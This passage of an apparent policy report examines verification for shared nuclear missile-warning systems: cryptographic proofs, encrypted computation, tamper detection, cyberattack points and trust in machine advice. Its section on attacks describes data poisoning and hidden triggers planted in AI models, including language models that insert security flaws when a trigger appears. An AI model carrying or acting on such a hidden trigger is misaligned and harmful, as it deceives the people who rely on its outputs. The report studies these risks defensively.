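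Along with the envelope, the owner sends a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden change follows the treaty's rules. A rule might require a rail journey to take between 72 and 80 hours. If a blizzard delayed the train by a day, the owner could not produce the usual proof and would have to declare and explain an exception.

At agreed intervals, each side can ask the other to open parts of a few envelopes. Suppose Russia asks where one event took place and what was done. The United States reveals that it was maintenance in Texas, and Russia checks this against the commitment it received months earlier. Until then, Russia does not know which envelopes concern the same warhead or how many warheads the system covers. Spot checks make lying riskier, because the owner does not know which records it will have to open, and the other side can compare those records with satellite images or other intelligence.

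Neither government would trust a hash function chosen by the other, so the prototype uses an American and a Russian one side by side. A cheat would have to break both to alter a record undetected. Secrecy is less well protected, because the rival receives both outputs and a weakness in either function might reveal something about the record.

The project team demonstrated an earlier prototype to the US State Department in 2023. The system suits warheads because they move rarely and their owners already keep detailed records. Mobile launchers on patrol would be harder to cover because the timing of their updates might reveal a pattern, even if the contents of every update stayed secret.

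### Calculating with hidden data

A shared warning system would have to combine live data from two governments, as well as prove facts about stored records. One way to combine the data is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The answer is also encrypted, so only someone with the key can read it.

Turturica and Iancu (2023), in *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, used homomorphic encryption to run a small neural network that compares a warhead with a trusted one. On simulated gamma-ray data, the network was right 100% of the time without encryption and 93.4% of the time with it. The encrypted version accepted no fakes but rejected 22.5% of the genuine warheads, because encryption added noise and the software could handle only very small numbers.

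If the warhead network wrongly rejected a warhead, inspectors could test it again. A missile warning system with a similar error rate would be useless, because officers would have no time to repeat the test. The warhead network also had an easier task, since it only had to check whether two measurements matched, while a warning model would have to recognise an attack that nobody had ever recorded.

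In secure multiparty computation, several computers work on pieces of the data, and none has enough pieces to reconstruct it. In an example from Varkel (2026), *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat*, one party has the number 25, another has 33, and they want to learn only the sum. Each splits its number into three random-looking shares and sends one to each of three servers. All addition is done without the hundreds digit, so 101 becomes 1.

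| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 25 | 57 | 13 | 55 | 25 |
| Shares of 33 | 44 | 30 | 59 | 33 |
| Sum on each server | 1 | 43 | 14 | 58 |

Each server adds its two shares and reports the result, and the three results add up to 58. This reveals neither number to any server. In this simple example, the two parties do learn each other's numbers, because each can subtract its own from the sum. In a more complicated calculation, a single answer usually reveals much less. The secrecy also depends on the servers not pooling their shares, so the two rivals would have to choose operators they trusted never to do so.

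### Satellites that might collide

Satellite operators face a problem similar to that of shared warning. They all want to avoid an accident, but the data that would help prevent one is sensitive. In 2009 a dead Russian satellite hit a working American one, leaving more than 1,800 pieces of debris at least 10 centimetres across. *Encrypted Computation of Collision Probability for Secure Satellite Conjunction Analysis* (Suh, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) explains that operators fear that sharing exact orbits could help an enemy attack their satellites or reveal commercial secrets.

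To estimate the risk that two satellites will collide, a computer needs their positions, speeds and sizes, and the uncertainty in each position. It calculates when they will be closest and how likely they are to hit each other. Suh and colleagues designed a method that estimates this likelihood from many random samples of where the satellites might be, using a third party's server and encrypted data from two operators. Years earlier, *Secure Floating-Point Arithmetic and Private Satellite Collision Analysis* (Kamm and Willemson, 2013) showed that a private version of the calculation was feasible, and *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities* (Hemenway, Lu and colleagues, 2016) presented a more precise one.

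The European Space Agency is funding ShareSat, a system that the Estonian company Cybernetica is developing from a prototype published in 2015 (Valdma and Veskus, 2025, *Decade of Advancement*). It uses three servers, as in Varkel's example. Operators learn which satellites might collide, the probability of a collision and when the satellites will be closest, but not each other's orbits.

Varkel tested one step of the calculation on real orbits from the agency. The data gives each satellite's position once a minute, so the servers have to estimate where it was in between, using positions they cannot read. Estimating from the two nearest points gave an average error of about 15 kilometres, because orbits are curved. Using six points reduced the error to 3 centimetres, well within the agency's target of 1 metre. The servers could therefore produce a precise answer from hidden data, but the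 developers could confirm this only because they had the true positions to compare.

The satellite case is easier than missile warning for several reasons. The laws of motion provide the formula, while deciding whether a launch is part of an attack also requires a judgement about intentions. Operators of satellites in distant orbits may have days or weeks to coordinate. An operator also has little reason to falsify its data, because it seldom gains from a collision, whereas a state that had launched an attack would have a strong reason to falsify its data.

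### Minutes or months

The reported times come from different years and different equipment, so they are only a rough guide.

| Method | Reported time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Preloaded detectors (Philippe and colleagues) | About 40 minutes | Ten exposures of one simple object |
| Rotating mask (Marleau) | Up to an hour | Design limit for telling two objects apart |
| Sealed declaration (Perry) | About 37 minutes to prepare, under 0.025 seconds to check | Proof that one update follows the rules |
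| Opening part of a declaration (Perry) | Under 1 second | Preparing and checking the answer |
| Encrypted neural network (Turturica and Iancu) | About 350 hours | A small set of test comparisons on one processor thread |

A president may have only a few minutes to deliberate during an alarm, so the warhead measurements should be made in peacetime. Hecla and Danagoulian's *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (2018) found in simulations that a neutron measurement could take less than a second, but inspectors would still have to travel to the site and examine the equipment. The encrypted network is also far too slow to use during an alarm, although Turturica and Iancu expect specialised hardware to speed up such calculations by several orders of magnitude.

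Joint computation is the most promising method for live data. In 2016 Hemenway and colleagues ran a satellite check in a few minutes on an ordinary laptop. Ten years later Brandon, Stillman and colleagues, in *The Final Security Frontier*, ran a related collision-avoidance calculation between two parties in 7.38 seconds on hardware suitable for use in space. They saved part of that time by protecting the data on sensor uncertainty but not the satellites' positions, which outsiders can observe anyway.

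The 7.38-second time is for parties that follow the procedure and merely try to learn what they can from it. Nuclear rivals would need protection against a participant that deliberately broke the rules. Brandon and colleagues tested that protection in a different task with three satellites, where it raised the time from 0.28 to 2.7 seconds. If the two-party calculation slowed by the same factor of about ten, it would take a little over a minute. This extrapolates between different procedures, but it suggests that a simple joint check might be fast enough to use in a crisis if the communication links still worked.

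Sealed declarations could also help in a crisis, because governments could do the slow work beforehand. A state might seal its schedule of missile tests for the coming year. If a rival's radar then detected a launch, the state could open the entry for that test within seconds and keep the rest secret. The rival would know that the entry had existed before the alarm. An attacker could prepare a false entry, so officers would still have to compare the missile's path with the announced one, as with an ordinary launch notice. The schedule would not help if a faulty chip caused the alarm, because there would be no entry to open.

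### What a proof leaves open

Mathematicians could one day break some of these protections. Perry's system relies on hash functions and the standard proof method Groth16, while Turturica and Iancu's encryption relies on the difficulty of solving certain equations that contain random errors. The danger is greatest for data that a rival can store for decades and attack later. The physical comparisons and the method of splitting numbers into random shares do not depend on any hard mathematical problem, but they have other weaknesses.

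Even unbreakable encryption would not protect a secret that the agreed answer reveals. Suppose two governments jointly compute whether their sensors agree about a launch. Each time one of them tests a missile, it learns whether the other's satellites detected the launch. After enough tests from different places, it could map the blind spots the other side was trying to hide. The governments could limit how often they run the computation or run it only during an alarm, but they would then have less practice with the system before they needed it.

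A proof also doesn't establish that the underlying data was true. A state could seal a false record, prove that it followed every rule and later open it correctly. Perry acknowledges that verification depends on accurate data and argues that governments have good reason to keep their own warhead records accurate, because errors could lead to a lost or stolen weapon. This is a fair argument about the database a government uses itself, but a state determined to cheat could maintain a second one for its rival.

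Unlike the database, the warhead instruments measure the object instead of relying on its owner's description, but they cannot find a warhead that the owner never presented. A missile warning feed has the same weakness as the database unless the receiving side can check the sensor, and encryption alone cannot solve the problem of sensor tampering. In the earlier crisis example, if officers thought an attacker would falsify its feed half the time, a silent feed left the chance of an attack at 84%. A flawless proof that the software had processed that feed correctly would not change that figure.

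## Attacks on the shared system itself

Encryption can keep a state's data secret, but officers also need to know that the sensor, the software and the report on their screens are genuine. That assurance has to come from the verification layer, which consists of the sensors, data links, software and procedures each side uses to confirm that the information it receives is true. Anyone who wanted to mislead two nuclear powers at once would have good reason to attack this layer. The evidence on such attacks comes from a laboratory test of an inspection instrument, experiments with AI models, strikes on radars in recent wars and theories about cyber operations.

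### Where an attacker could interfere

| Point of attack | Who might gain | What officers would see |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors deceived by decoys or false signals | A rival that wants to hide or invent a launch | Normal readings of something that is not there |
| Data altered on its way from the sensor | A rival, or a third state that wants the two to fight | Plausible data that may conflict with other sensors |
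| Corrupted training data | A rival that supplied some of the data | A model that does well in most tests but errs in certain cases |
| Hidden behaviour in the finished model | Whoever built or last updated the model | Correct results until a particular input appears |
| Tampered instrument | The state on whose territory it stands | Correct results during ordinary checks |
| Forged summary | A faction at home that wants war, or wants the sharing to end | A clear report that the raw data does not support |
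| Outage | A state about to strike, or a third state at war with one of the two | A blank screen |

In 1983 sunlight triggered a false alarm from a Soviet satellite. Deliberately deceiving a whole network of sensors would be much harder than deceiving one satellite. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that an attacker would need a different way into each type of sensor, and that software could discard a reading that all the others contradicted. She makes exceptions for launch areas covered by only one sensor and for networks with many sensors from the same manufacturer. A shared system could easily have the first weakness, because states afraid of exposing their forces would contribute as few sensors as possible.

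Schneider is more worried about the hubs that combine data from many sensors. An attacker could cut a hub's electricity or cooling, but backups would soon restore it, so this would appeal mainly to a state that was about to strike. Attacking the links is difficult too. An attacker would need physical access to a cable, or would have to be within range of a radio link and break its encryption. Links to fixed satellite stations are somewhat easier targets. She considers changing the data in a running hub the most dangerous attack, because even small changes could make operators distrust everything the hub produces, particularly if they do not understand its algorithms. A shared AI centre would be this kind of hub. Her argument comes from network theory, so it is a better guide to where an attack would do the most damage than to how likely one is.

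The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 show what altered data can look like. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, reason that if false alarms can happen by mistake, causing them deliberately must be at least technically possible. They add that a real attacker would need good intelligence and a way to avoid detection, and that NORAD did discover its errors. Lindsay, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear War*, writes that the difficulty of gaining remote, covert control of nuclear command systems "cannot be overstated". A shared system would reduce that difficulty, because each rival would have a legitimate connection to it and perhaps its own copy of the software.

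Su and colleagues warn that a cyber operation could corrupt an AI model's training data, and that the model's opacity would make the resulting errors hard to notice. The Future of Life Institute, in its *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), is particularly concerned about synthetic data, which here would mean simulated attacks. Neither source reports a test, but experiments on other kinds of AI show that the technique works. In a 2017 paper that Schneider cites, Xinyun Chen and colleagues planted about 50 false examples in the training data of a face-recognition system. The system then misidentified people in more than 90% of attempts when shown a pattern the researchers had chosen. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger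 in language models of very different sizes.

Training data for missile warning would be much harder for an outsider to reach than text on the public internet. But if both rivals supplied simulated attacks to train a shared model, each could use its legitimate access to include a few misleading ones.

A developer could also build in the hidden behaviour directly. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained language models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The trigger in a warning model might be a radar pattern that only the attacker knew how to produce. The model could be accurate for years before the attacker used the trigger in a crisis.

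The evidence for forged reports comes mostly from public propaganda. During the 2026 war with Iran, the state-linked Tehran Times published a post, viewed more than 950,000 times, with "before and after" satellite images of an American radar that it said was in Qatar. DW's *Fact check* (2026) found that the first image was genuine but showed a US naval base in Bahrain, and that AI had produced the second. Trained analysts with their own satellites would be much harder to fool, but a president who received only a summary might still be fooled. The idea is older than modern AI. Gartzke and Lindsay describe documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained during the Cold War about an alleged American programme called CANOPY WING, which supposedly included computer-simulated voices that would give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines.

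The risk of outages needs the least proof. Ukrainian drones attacked two early-warning radars at Armavir in Russia in May 2024, and an attack on a radar at Orsk a few days later failed, according to *Droning Russia's nuke radars is the dumbest thing Ukraine can do*, an opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft. Its claim that the world may have come close to a nuclear accident is hard to test, but the Armavir attack is good evidence that a third state may damage a nuclear power's sensors during a different war.

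Iran's early strikes on American forces similarly concentrated on systems that detect incoming attacks, as well as aircraft hangars, according to an Associated Press analysis published by ABC News, *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings* (2026). By the end of August, Iran and its allies had damaged or destroyed structures at 26 sites. The detection systems were part of regional defences, and Iran had no nuclear strike to conceal, so officers would have been wrong to treat every lost sensor as the start of a nuclear attack.

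### Equipment that two adversaries must trust

If the United States installed a sensor at a Russian missile base, Russia, as the host, would want to be sure that the sensor was safe, stored no secrets and sent nothing except the agreed data. Arms control specialists call this check certification. The United States, as the inspector, would want to be sure that the sensor worked as intended and that nobody had tampered with it, a check called authentication.

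Each task makes the other harder. To certify a device, the host needs to take it apart, possibly with no inspector in the room, which gives the host an ideal opportunity to alter it. The inspector wants to examine everything the device has recorded, but that might include the secrets the host is trying to protect.

Under New START, the United States and Russia managed the risk of tampering for very simple equipment. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that an inspecting state that brought its own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, to the host country 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle the equipment during an eight-hour examination with an inspector present, and stored it at a host facility between uses. The treaty allowed only basic neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear.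 Inspectors checked that the counters responded to a test source but did little to check the electronics for tampering.

A warning sensor would be harder to protect than the neutron counters because it would have to run continuously for years on the host's territory, giving the host far more time alone with it. It would also need software to interpret what it detected, while the counters only had to count neutrons.

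### A test for tampering

Vavrek and colleagues tried to detect tampering by comparing a device's behaviour before and after the host had possession of it. Their method adapts fuzz testing, in which programmers feed a program random inputs to see whether it fails. The inspectors first run the device with a secret series of random settings and record the results. When they get the device back, they repeat the same series. If someone has changed the hardware, firmware or software, some of the results should differ. Checking only that the main program's code is unchanged would miss an alteration elsewhere, such as in a software library the program uses.

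Radioactive decay is random, so even an honest device never gives the same results twice. Vavrek and colleagues sorted the gamma rays into 1,024 energy channels and calculated a score for each pair of runs:

score = average over all channels of (first count − second count)² ÷ (first count + second count)

Suppose a channel records 400 gamma rays in the first run. Chance alone would typically change the count by about 28 in the second run, and 28² ÷ 828 is about 0.95, so an average near 1 means the runs match. If tampering raised the count to 440, that change would add 40² ÷ 840, or about 1.9, on top of the random variation.

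The team built a gamma-ray detector from a sodium iodide crystal and an ordinary small computer, and used a weak caesium source in place of a warhead. They then acted as a host that wanted to remove some nuclear material from a weapon without the inspectors noticing.

In the first attack, altered software added about 10% to the count to compensate for 10% of the material being missing, but only between 2 and 3 p.m. on the day of the inspection. The team ran 100 measurements of 30 seconds each, varying two detector settings and setting the computer's clock to different times between 1 and 4 p.m. With the unaltered software, every score was below the alarm threshold of 2. With the altered software, 38 of the 100 scores exceeded it, roughly as expected because the malicious code was active for one of the three hours.

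In the second attack, which did not depend on the time, the software compared the total count with the number a genuine warhead should produce, then added or dropped gamma rays to bring it closer. The random settings changed the totals, so the software altered readings that had nothing wrong with them. The score exceeded a threshold of 4 in 70 of 100 runs. One run with the honest device also exceeded it, possibly because the detector had just started up.

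The test is good evidence that the method can expose a hidden change without anyone knowing where to look, but much weaker evidence that it would catch tampering by a capable government. The same team designed the attacks and the test, and each attack depended on something that the random settings happened to vary. If a hidden trigger responded to only 1% of the test inputs, 100 random tests would miss it 37% of the time. If it responded to one in a million, they would almost certainly miss it. Vavrek and colleagues give the example of code that activates only when it detects uranium or plutonium, which no test with caesium would reveal. They compare it to the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected emissions tests and behaved differently during them.

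The thresholds were also somewhat improvised. The team doubled the threshold for the second attack, probably because the detector's sensitivity had drifted, even though both series took place in the same laboratory within a few hours of each other. An untampered device that travelled to another continent and back might fail the test because of a change in temperature.

Secrecy limits the method further, because instruments designed to protect warhead secrets may reduce a measurement to between one bit of information (a "yes" or "no") and six, which leaves inspectors little to compare. A shared warning model that reported only "space launch, high confidence" would also give them little to compare. They could compare the model's internal calculations instead, but these might reveal how the other side's sensors work.

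Vavrek and colleagues still described authentication as an open problem. They planned to try their method on the software of a fibre-optic seal for warhead containers. Other researchers have made the equipment simpler, for instance by building radiation detectors from vintage electronics, whose makers are very unlikely to have planned to sabotage a future inspection. Inspectors can also open the Sandia team's rotating-mask instrument. Neither approach would work for a large AI model, because nobody can understand one by looking inside it, as they could with a simple circuit.

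### When the feed goes dark

An attacker who cannot alter a shared feed may still be able to cut it off. How much an outage should worry officers depends on how often the feed fails for other reasons. The figures below are illustrative.

Suppose that in a crisis the chance of an attack in any one hour is 1 in 1,000. The feed fails in half of all attacks, because the attacker sabotages it, and in 1% of hours without an attack. The likelihood ratio of an outage is 0.5 ÷ 0.01, or 50, so an outage raises the odds of an attack from 1:999 to 50:999, a chance of about 4.8%. If the feed instead fails in 10% of hours without an attack, the likelihood ratio is only 5 and the chance is about 0.5%.

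| Share of hours with a harmless outage | Time without the feed each year | Chance of attack when the feed goes dark | Chance if there is also a satellite alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 hours | 33% | more than 99.9% |
| 1% | 88 hours | 4.8% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 876 hours | 0.5% | 98% |

A more reliable feed is available more often when officers need it, but its failures cause more alarm. If harmless outages total only nine hours a year, a dark screen in a crisis would mean a 33% chance of attack. That is below the 75% at which the secure state in the earlier example would launch, but well above the vulnerable state's 17% threshold. Adding backup links has the same effect. If two independent links each fail harmlessly in 10% of hours, both fail together in only 1%, so losing both is as alarming as losing a single link that fails harmlessly in 1% of hours.

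The last column shows why an outage during a false alarm would be so dangerous. An honest feed that showed nothing would have lowered the chance of an attack from 91% to 33%. If the feed fails instead, officers lose that reassurance and may take its absence as further evidence of an attack. A third state that wanted the two rivals to fight could wait for a false alarm and cut the connection, without having to fake any missiles.

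The column assumes that the alarm and the outage have unrelated causes. If a single fault at a ground station might have produced both, the outage adds little evidence of an attack. The rate of harmless outages may also change in a crisis. Officers who learned in peacetime that the feed fails in 1% of hours would take an outage to mean a 4.8% chance of attack. If a conventional war or sabotage by a third state had raised the failure rate to 10%, the correct figure would be 0.5%.

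### Suspicion without an attack

A shared system can also fail because people wrongly believe that someone has attacked it. In the earlier example, a silent feed stopped the secure state from launching when officers thought there was a 10% chance that an attacker would falsify it, but not when they thought the chance was 50%. A convincing rumour that the rival had broken into the system could therefore change the decision even if every reading was true.

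The war with Iran produced this kind of confusion within days. The European Broadcasting Union reported in *AI on the frontlines* that social media users were sharing false material as real and wrongly flagging real images as false. Iran did hit the American base in Bahrain, and genuine satellite images showed the damage. But a viewer who learned that the Tehran Times picture was fake might reasonably but wrongly have concluded that the attack never happened.

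Governments sometimes make such claims harder to check. DW noted that many satellite companies had restricted public access to detailed images to prevent their use in targeting, and fabricated images partly filled the gap. In November 2026 US Central Command denied that Iran had destroyed an American radar in Bahrain, according to CNA's *Iran targeted US radar system in Bahrain* (2026). A state at war has good reasons to hide the condition of its sensors, but its partner in a shared system would then not know whether missing data meant damage, deception or an ordinary fault.

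A government that wanted to keep its forces on alert, or a faction within it, could also dismiss reassuring data by claiming it was forged. The claim would be hard to disprove quickly, because the full evidence might include sensor readings that the other side wanted to keep secret.

Schneider finds that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially when they suspect a cyberattack. Her evidence comes from past false alarms and wargames, including those in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). But the same caution would lead officers to doubt a reassuring feed, so the habit of distrusting screens, which prevented disaster in 1979, could increase the danger.

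### Why an attacker would stay silent

States can show off their nuclear weapons without making them much less useful, because the other side has no reliable defence. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that this is not true of cyber operations, because a state that proves it has broken into a rival's network lets the rival close the gap. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. A state can therefore carry out such an operation or save it for later, but it can seldom use it as a threat.

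A state that has secretly disabled part of its rival's system cannot tell the rival without giving up its advantage. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem and expect it to be most dangerous when the target is a nuclear command system. In a crisis, the attacker stands firm because it believes the attack has given it the upper hand. The rival, unaware of the intrusion, also stands firm because it thinks its deterrent still works, so each expects the other to back down.

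They set out what might happen in a crisis according to whether there has been an intrusion and what the target detects.

| | No intrusion | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Target detects nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely |
| Target detects an intrusion but cannot remove it | The rival can bluff, or the target may rush to strike | The rival can coerce the target, or the target may rush to strike |
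| Target detects an intrusion and removes it | Mistrust grows | Mistrust grows |

The left-hand column includes false detections, in which the target believes it has found an intrusion that never happened. These can do almost as much harm as real ones. Gartzke and Lindsay think the danger is greatest between a strong cyber power and a weaker nuclear state, such as the United States and North Korea, because the stronger side is more likely to get in and the weaker side is less likely to notice.

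The argument is more persuasive about secrecy than about war. It requires the attacker to trust an untested operation to work, and a cautious leader might not risk losing a city by relying on one. Schneider reviews studies of past cyber operations and finds little evidence that they led to escalation, although hardly any of those operations involved nuclear forces. Gartzke and Lindsay describe the added risk as tiny but worth attention because the consequences would be severe.

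Applied to a shared system, their reasoning suggests that an intruder would leave the feed accurate for as long as possible. Lawfare's *Digital Strangelove* points out that states have to prepare such operations well in advance. The break-in would therefore probably happen in peacetime, while both governments were learning to rely on the system. If the rival discovered the intrusion, it would stop believing the feed during a later false alarm. That risk gives a state that wants peace a good reason to leave the system alone, but it would not restrain one that had already decided to attack.

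Spying on a shared system could cause the same trouble as attacking it. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), by James Acton, identifies three ways a cyber operation could lead to unintended war. A state may mistake espionage for an attack, malicious software may spread by accident from ordinary military systems into nuclear ones, or a state may blame its opponent for something a third party did. The first is especially likely in a shared system because each side would want to know how good the other's sensors were. An intruder who came only to gather information would also leave much the same traces as one who came to sabotage the system.

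### Which defences would help

Digital signatures are the cheapest defence. The sensor uses a secret key to attach a code to each message. The receiver can check that the code matches the message but cannot produce a valid code for a different one. Signatures would have exposed NORAD's corrupted messages in 1980, but not the Soviet false alarm in 1983, because the satellite would have signed the false warning. They would also have missed both attacks that Vavrek and colleagues tried if the computer had signed the counts after the malicious code changed them. The key therefore must be as close to the sensor as possible, inside a device that the host cannot open without being detected.

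Separate sensors protect against a wider range of attacks. If an attacker had a 10% chance of compromising each of three unrelated sensors, the chance of compromising all three would be 1 in 1,000. If all the data passed through one hub, the attacker would only have to compromise the hub. Schneider recommends duplicate hubs as the safest and most expensive solution. Defending a single hub better would cost less, but nobody can prove that the defences will hold. Gartzke and Lindsay also recommend varied components, so that one flaw does not affect everything. Rivals might find this easier than a single government would, since each could insist on its own equipment.

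Using more than one AI model helps only if the models differ, because copies would contain the same hidden trigger. Models that separate teams trained on separate data probably would not share a trigger, so an input that activated the trigger in one should make the models disagree. However, as described earlier, systems that make independent mistakes also disagree frequently.

For physical instruments, identical copies are more useful. Vavrek and colleagues suggest making several, choosing one at random for the real measurement and letting each side take others apart. If a host had tampered with five of ten instruments and the inspectors dismantled three at random, they would miss the tampering only about 8% of the time. If the host had tampered with only one, the inspectors would have a 1 in 10 chance of choosing it for the measurement.

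Agreed procedures for outages would take little effort and could prevent some of the worst mistakes. The two governments could give weeks of notice before maintenance, forbid it during a crisis, and keep a separate line open for reporting faults. Such reporting has a precedent in a 1971 agreement, in which Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile warning systems if it could create a risk of nuclear war. The two states' officers could also agree never to raise the alert level because of an outage alone. An attacker could exploit that rule by cutting the feed just before a strike, so the rule would be safe only if each state's own sensors could still detect the missiles.

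A promise not to attack the system would be harder to rely on. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that states could monitor a ban on cyber operations against nuclear command, because those operations depend on deception and even a state that benefited from the ban would want to keep its own options. Acton is more hopeful about restraint and shared norms, at least in the short term. A promise that covered only the shared system would be easier to check than a general ban, since both sides could examine the system's records. But it would not bind a third state, and a government might be unable to tell a third state's intrusion from its rival's.

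All of these defences can fail, so each state would also need to be able to manage without the system. Schneider calls for manual operation and for networks that lose their functions gradually instead of all at once. For a shared system, this would mean keeping national sensors and analysts at full strength and regularly rehearsing alarms with the feed switched off. But after ten quiet years, a finance ministry could reasonably ask why the country was paying for two warning systems. If the government closed the national one, an attacker could leave the country with no warning system by disabling the shared feed.

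## Machine advice in experiments, simulations and real crises

Even if nobody tampers with a shared system, officers and leaders must decide how much to trust it. They may follow it when it is wrong (automation bias) or reject it when it is right (algorithm aversion). The evidence on both mistakes comes from survey experiments, exercises, two real cases and simulations with language models. None of these involved one system advising two rivals at once.

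### Who follows a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly military aircraft from hostile ones. After five practice rounds, participants judged ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the picture hidden. In most rounds, they received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their initial answer after seeing it.

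Participants changed their answers 23% of the time, and more often when the task was harder. They were more likely to change an answer for a human than for an AI if the adviser had been extensively tested, but more likely to do so for an AI if the adviser was still being tested. Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's knowledge and experience of AI. People with middling scores seemed to rely on AI most, changing their answers after its advice 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for people with the lowest scores and 16% for those with the highest.

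However, the curve shows how often people changed their minds, and some of those changes were towards correct advice. Most participants were also bad at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5, so they had good reason to listen to anyone who seemed to know better.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up to the earlier survey, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 of the survey's participants of similar age and education. It used only the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all these rounds, including those where the advice was right, and the civilians did so in 9%. In the rounds where the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the civilians about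 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but whether the adviser was a human or a machine made little difference to them.

Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make undertrust the much more common mistake, but that figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. However, their reported total of 516 rounds is close to the roughly 519 easier rounds that would have had AI advice (236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in 44% of them). The count therefore probably includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who had no reason to change the answer.

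The cadets are a reasonable guide to how junior officers might handle a quick identification, though no lives depended on their answers. The experiment could not test whether people overlook a danger because the machine has not flagged it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz cites an older experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid, partly because they missed events it had not flagged. Missing such events matters for a shared warning feed, which would be silent almost all the time.

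### Doubt and overconfidence in exercises

*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a table-top exercise in which players were more suspicious of machines. The Institute for Security and Technology had AI researchers and policy specialists advise a national leader in a crisis among four fictional countries. In the first rounds, players considered whether to add AI to nuclear command and whether to match a rival that had done so. Later rounds introduced a single merged data stream, software that gave advice based on it, and an attack on that software. The last round dealt with targeting.

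Players expressed more confidence in human sources than in machine ones, but the organisers did not measure how much more. Some players argued that leaders have learned how far to discount a human source but not an algorithm. Others thought people overestimate human intelligence reports too. The policy specialists tended to distrust whatever they found hard to understand, while the AI researchers questioned whether the systems were realistic. Players feared corrupted data most when they depended on a single system that merged several data streams, which is how a shared AI model for two rivals would probably work.

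*Hacking Nuclear Stability* reports on a wargame that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with 580 players in 115 groups, at universities, military colleges and a nuclear weapons laboratory. Some groups had a cyber weapon that could break into the enemy's nuclear command system, some had a weakness in their own system, some had both and some had neither. Fear of their own weakness gave players no immediate reason to strike first, though the weakness did make them more willing to delegate or automate launch decisions. The greater danger came from groups that were confident in their cyber weapon, because this confidence encouraged more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

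Those results may not apply to a shared warning system, because the players doubted whether their own weapons would work, which is a reason to hesitate before using them. Doubting a report of "no attack" during an alarm gives an officer a reason to hurry instead. If the results do apply, a shared system that officers partly trust may be safer than one they trust completely.

### When the other side hands over control

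Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, studied how people react when a rival puts a machine in charge of its weapons. They surveyed British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents first read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there, without mentioning nuclear weapons. They then read a second version, in which Russia threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO does. Some were told that Putin would make the final decision, and the rest that an AI system would launch automatically.

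The first public survey, in September 2023, had 800 respondents. After each version of the threat, they estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon and said whether Britain should defy the threat. Explicit threats were more believable than the vague warning and made people more willing to back down. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a later article for a general audience, reports that automation made the threats even more credible and effective. Their research paper more cautiously reports that all three samples gave some evidence for the effect of automation, but that the evidence was inconsistent.

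Members of the public thought an automated system more likely to start a nuclear war by accident, while the politicians saw no significant difference. Automated threats also increased public support for military spending more than the vague warning did, which is bad for arms race stability. The effect was probably stronger because the scenario said British and American intelligence had confirmed that the Russian system was switched on, something a real government would seldom be so sure of.

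The study examined threats, so applying it to shared warning systems is an inference. A government might declare that its forces would respond automatically to the shared system's assessment, to make its threats more believable. Its rival would have a strong motive to tamper with that assessment, and a false alarm in the shared software could start a war without anyone deciding to fight.

### Why the findings on trust conflict

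In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz suggests that trust in a new technology often passes through three stages. Excitement first leads people to trust it more than it deserves. Failures then make them trust it too little, even as it improves. With enough experience, their trust matches its performance, which he calls calibration. He illustrates the second stage with leading Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading and repeating rifles were available.

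The survey of 9,000 people suggests a different order. People who knew least about AI were wary of it, those who knew a little relied on it most, and those who knew most were more selective. Both patterns could be right, because the survey compares individuals at one moment, while the stages describe how a profession's opinion changes over years. Horowitz acknowledges that some technologies skip the cycle and that individuals differ. The stages are a useful way to think about trust, but they do not predict when a particular military will reach each one.

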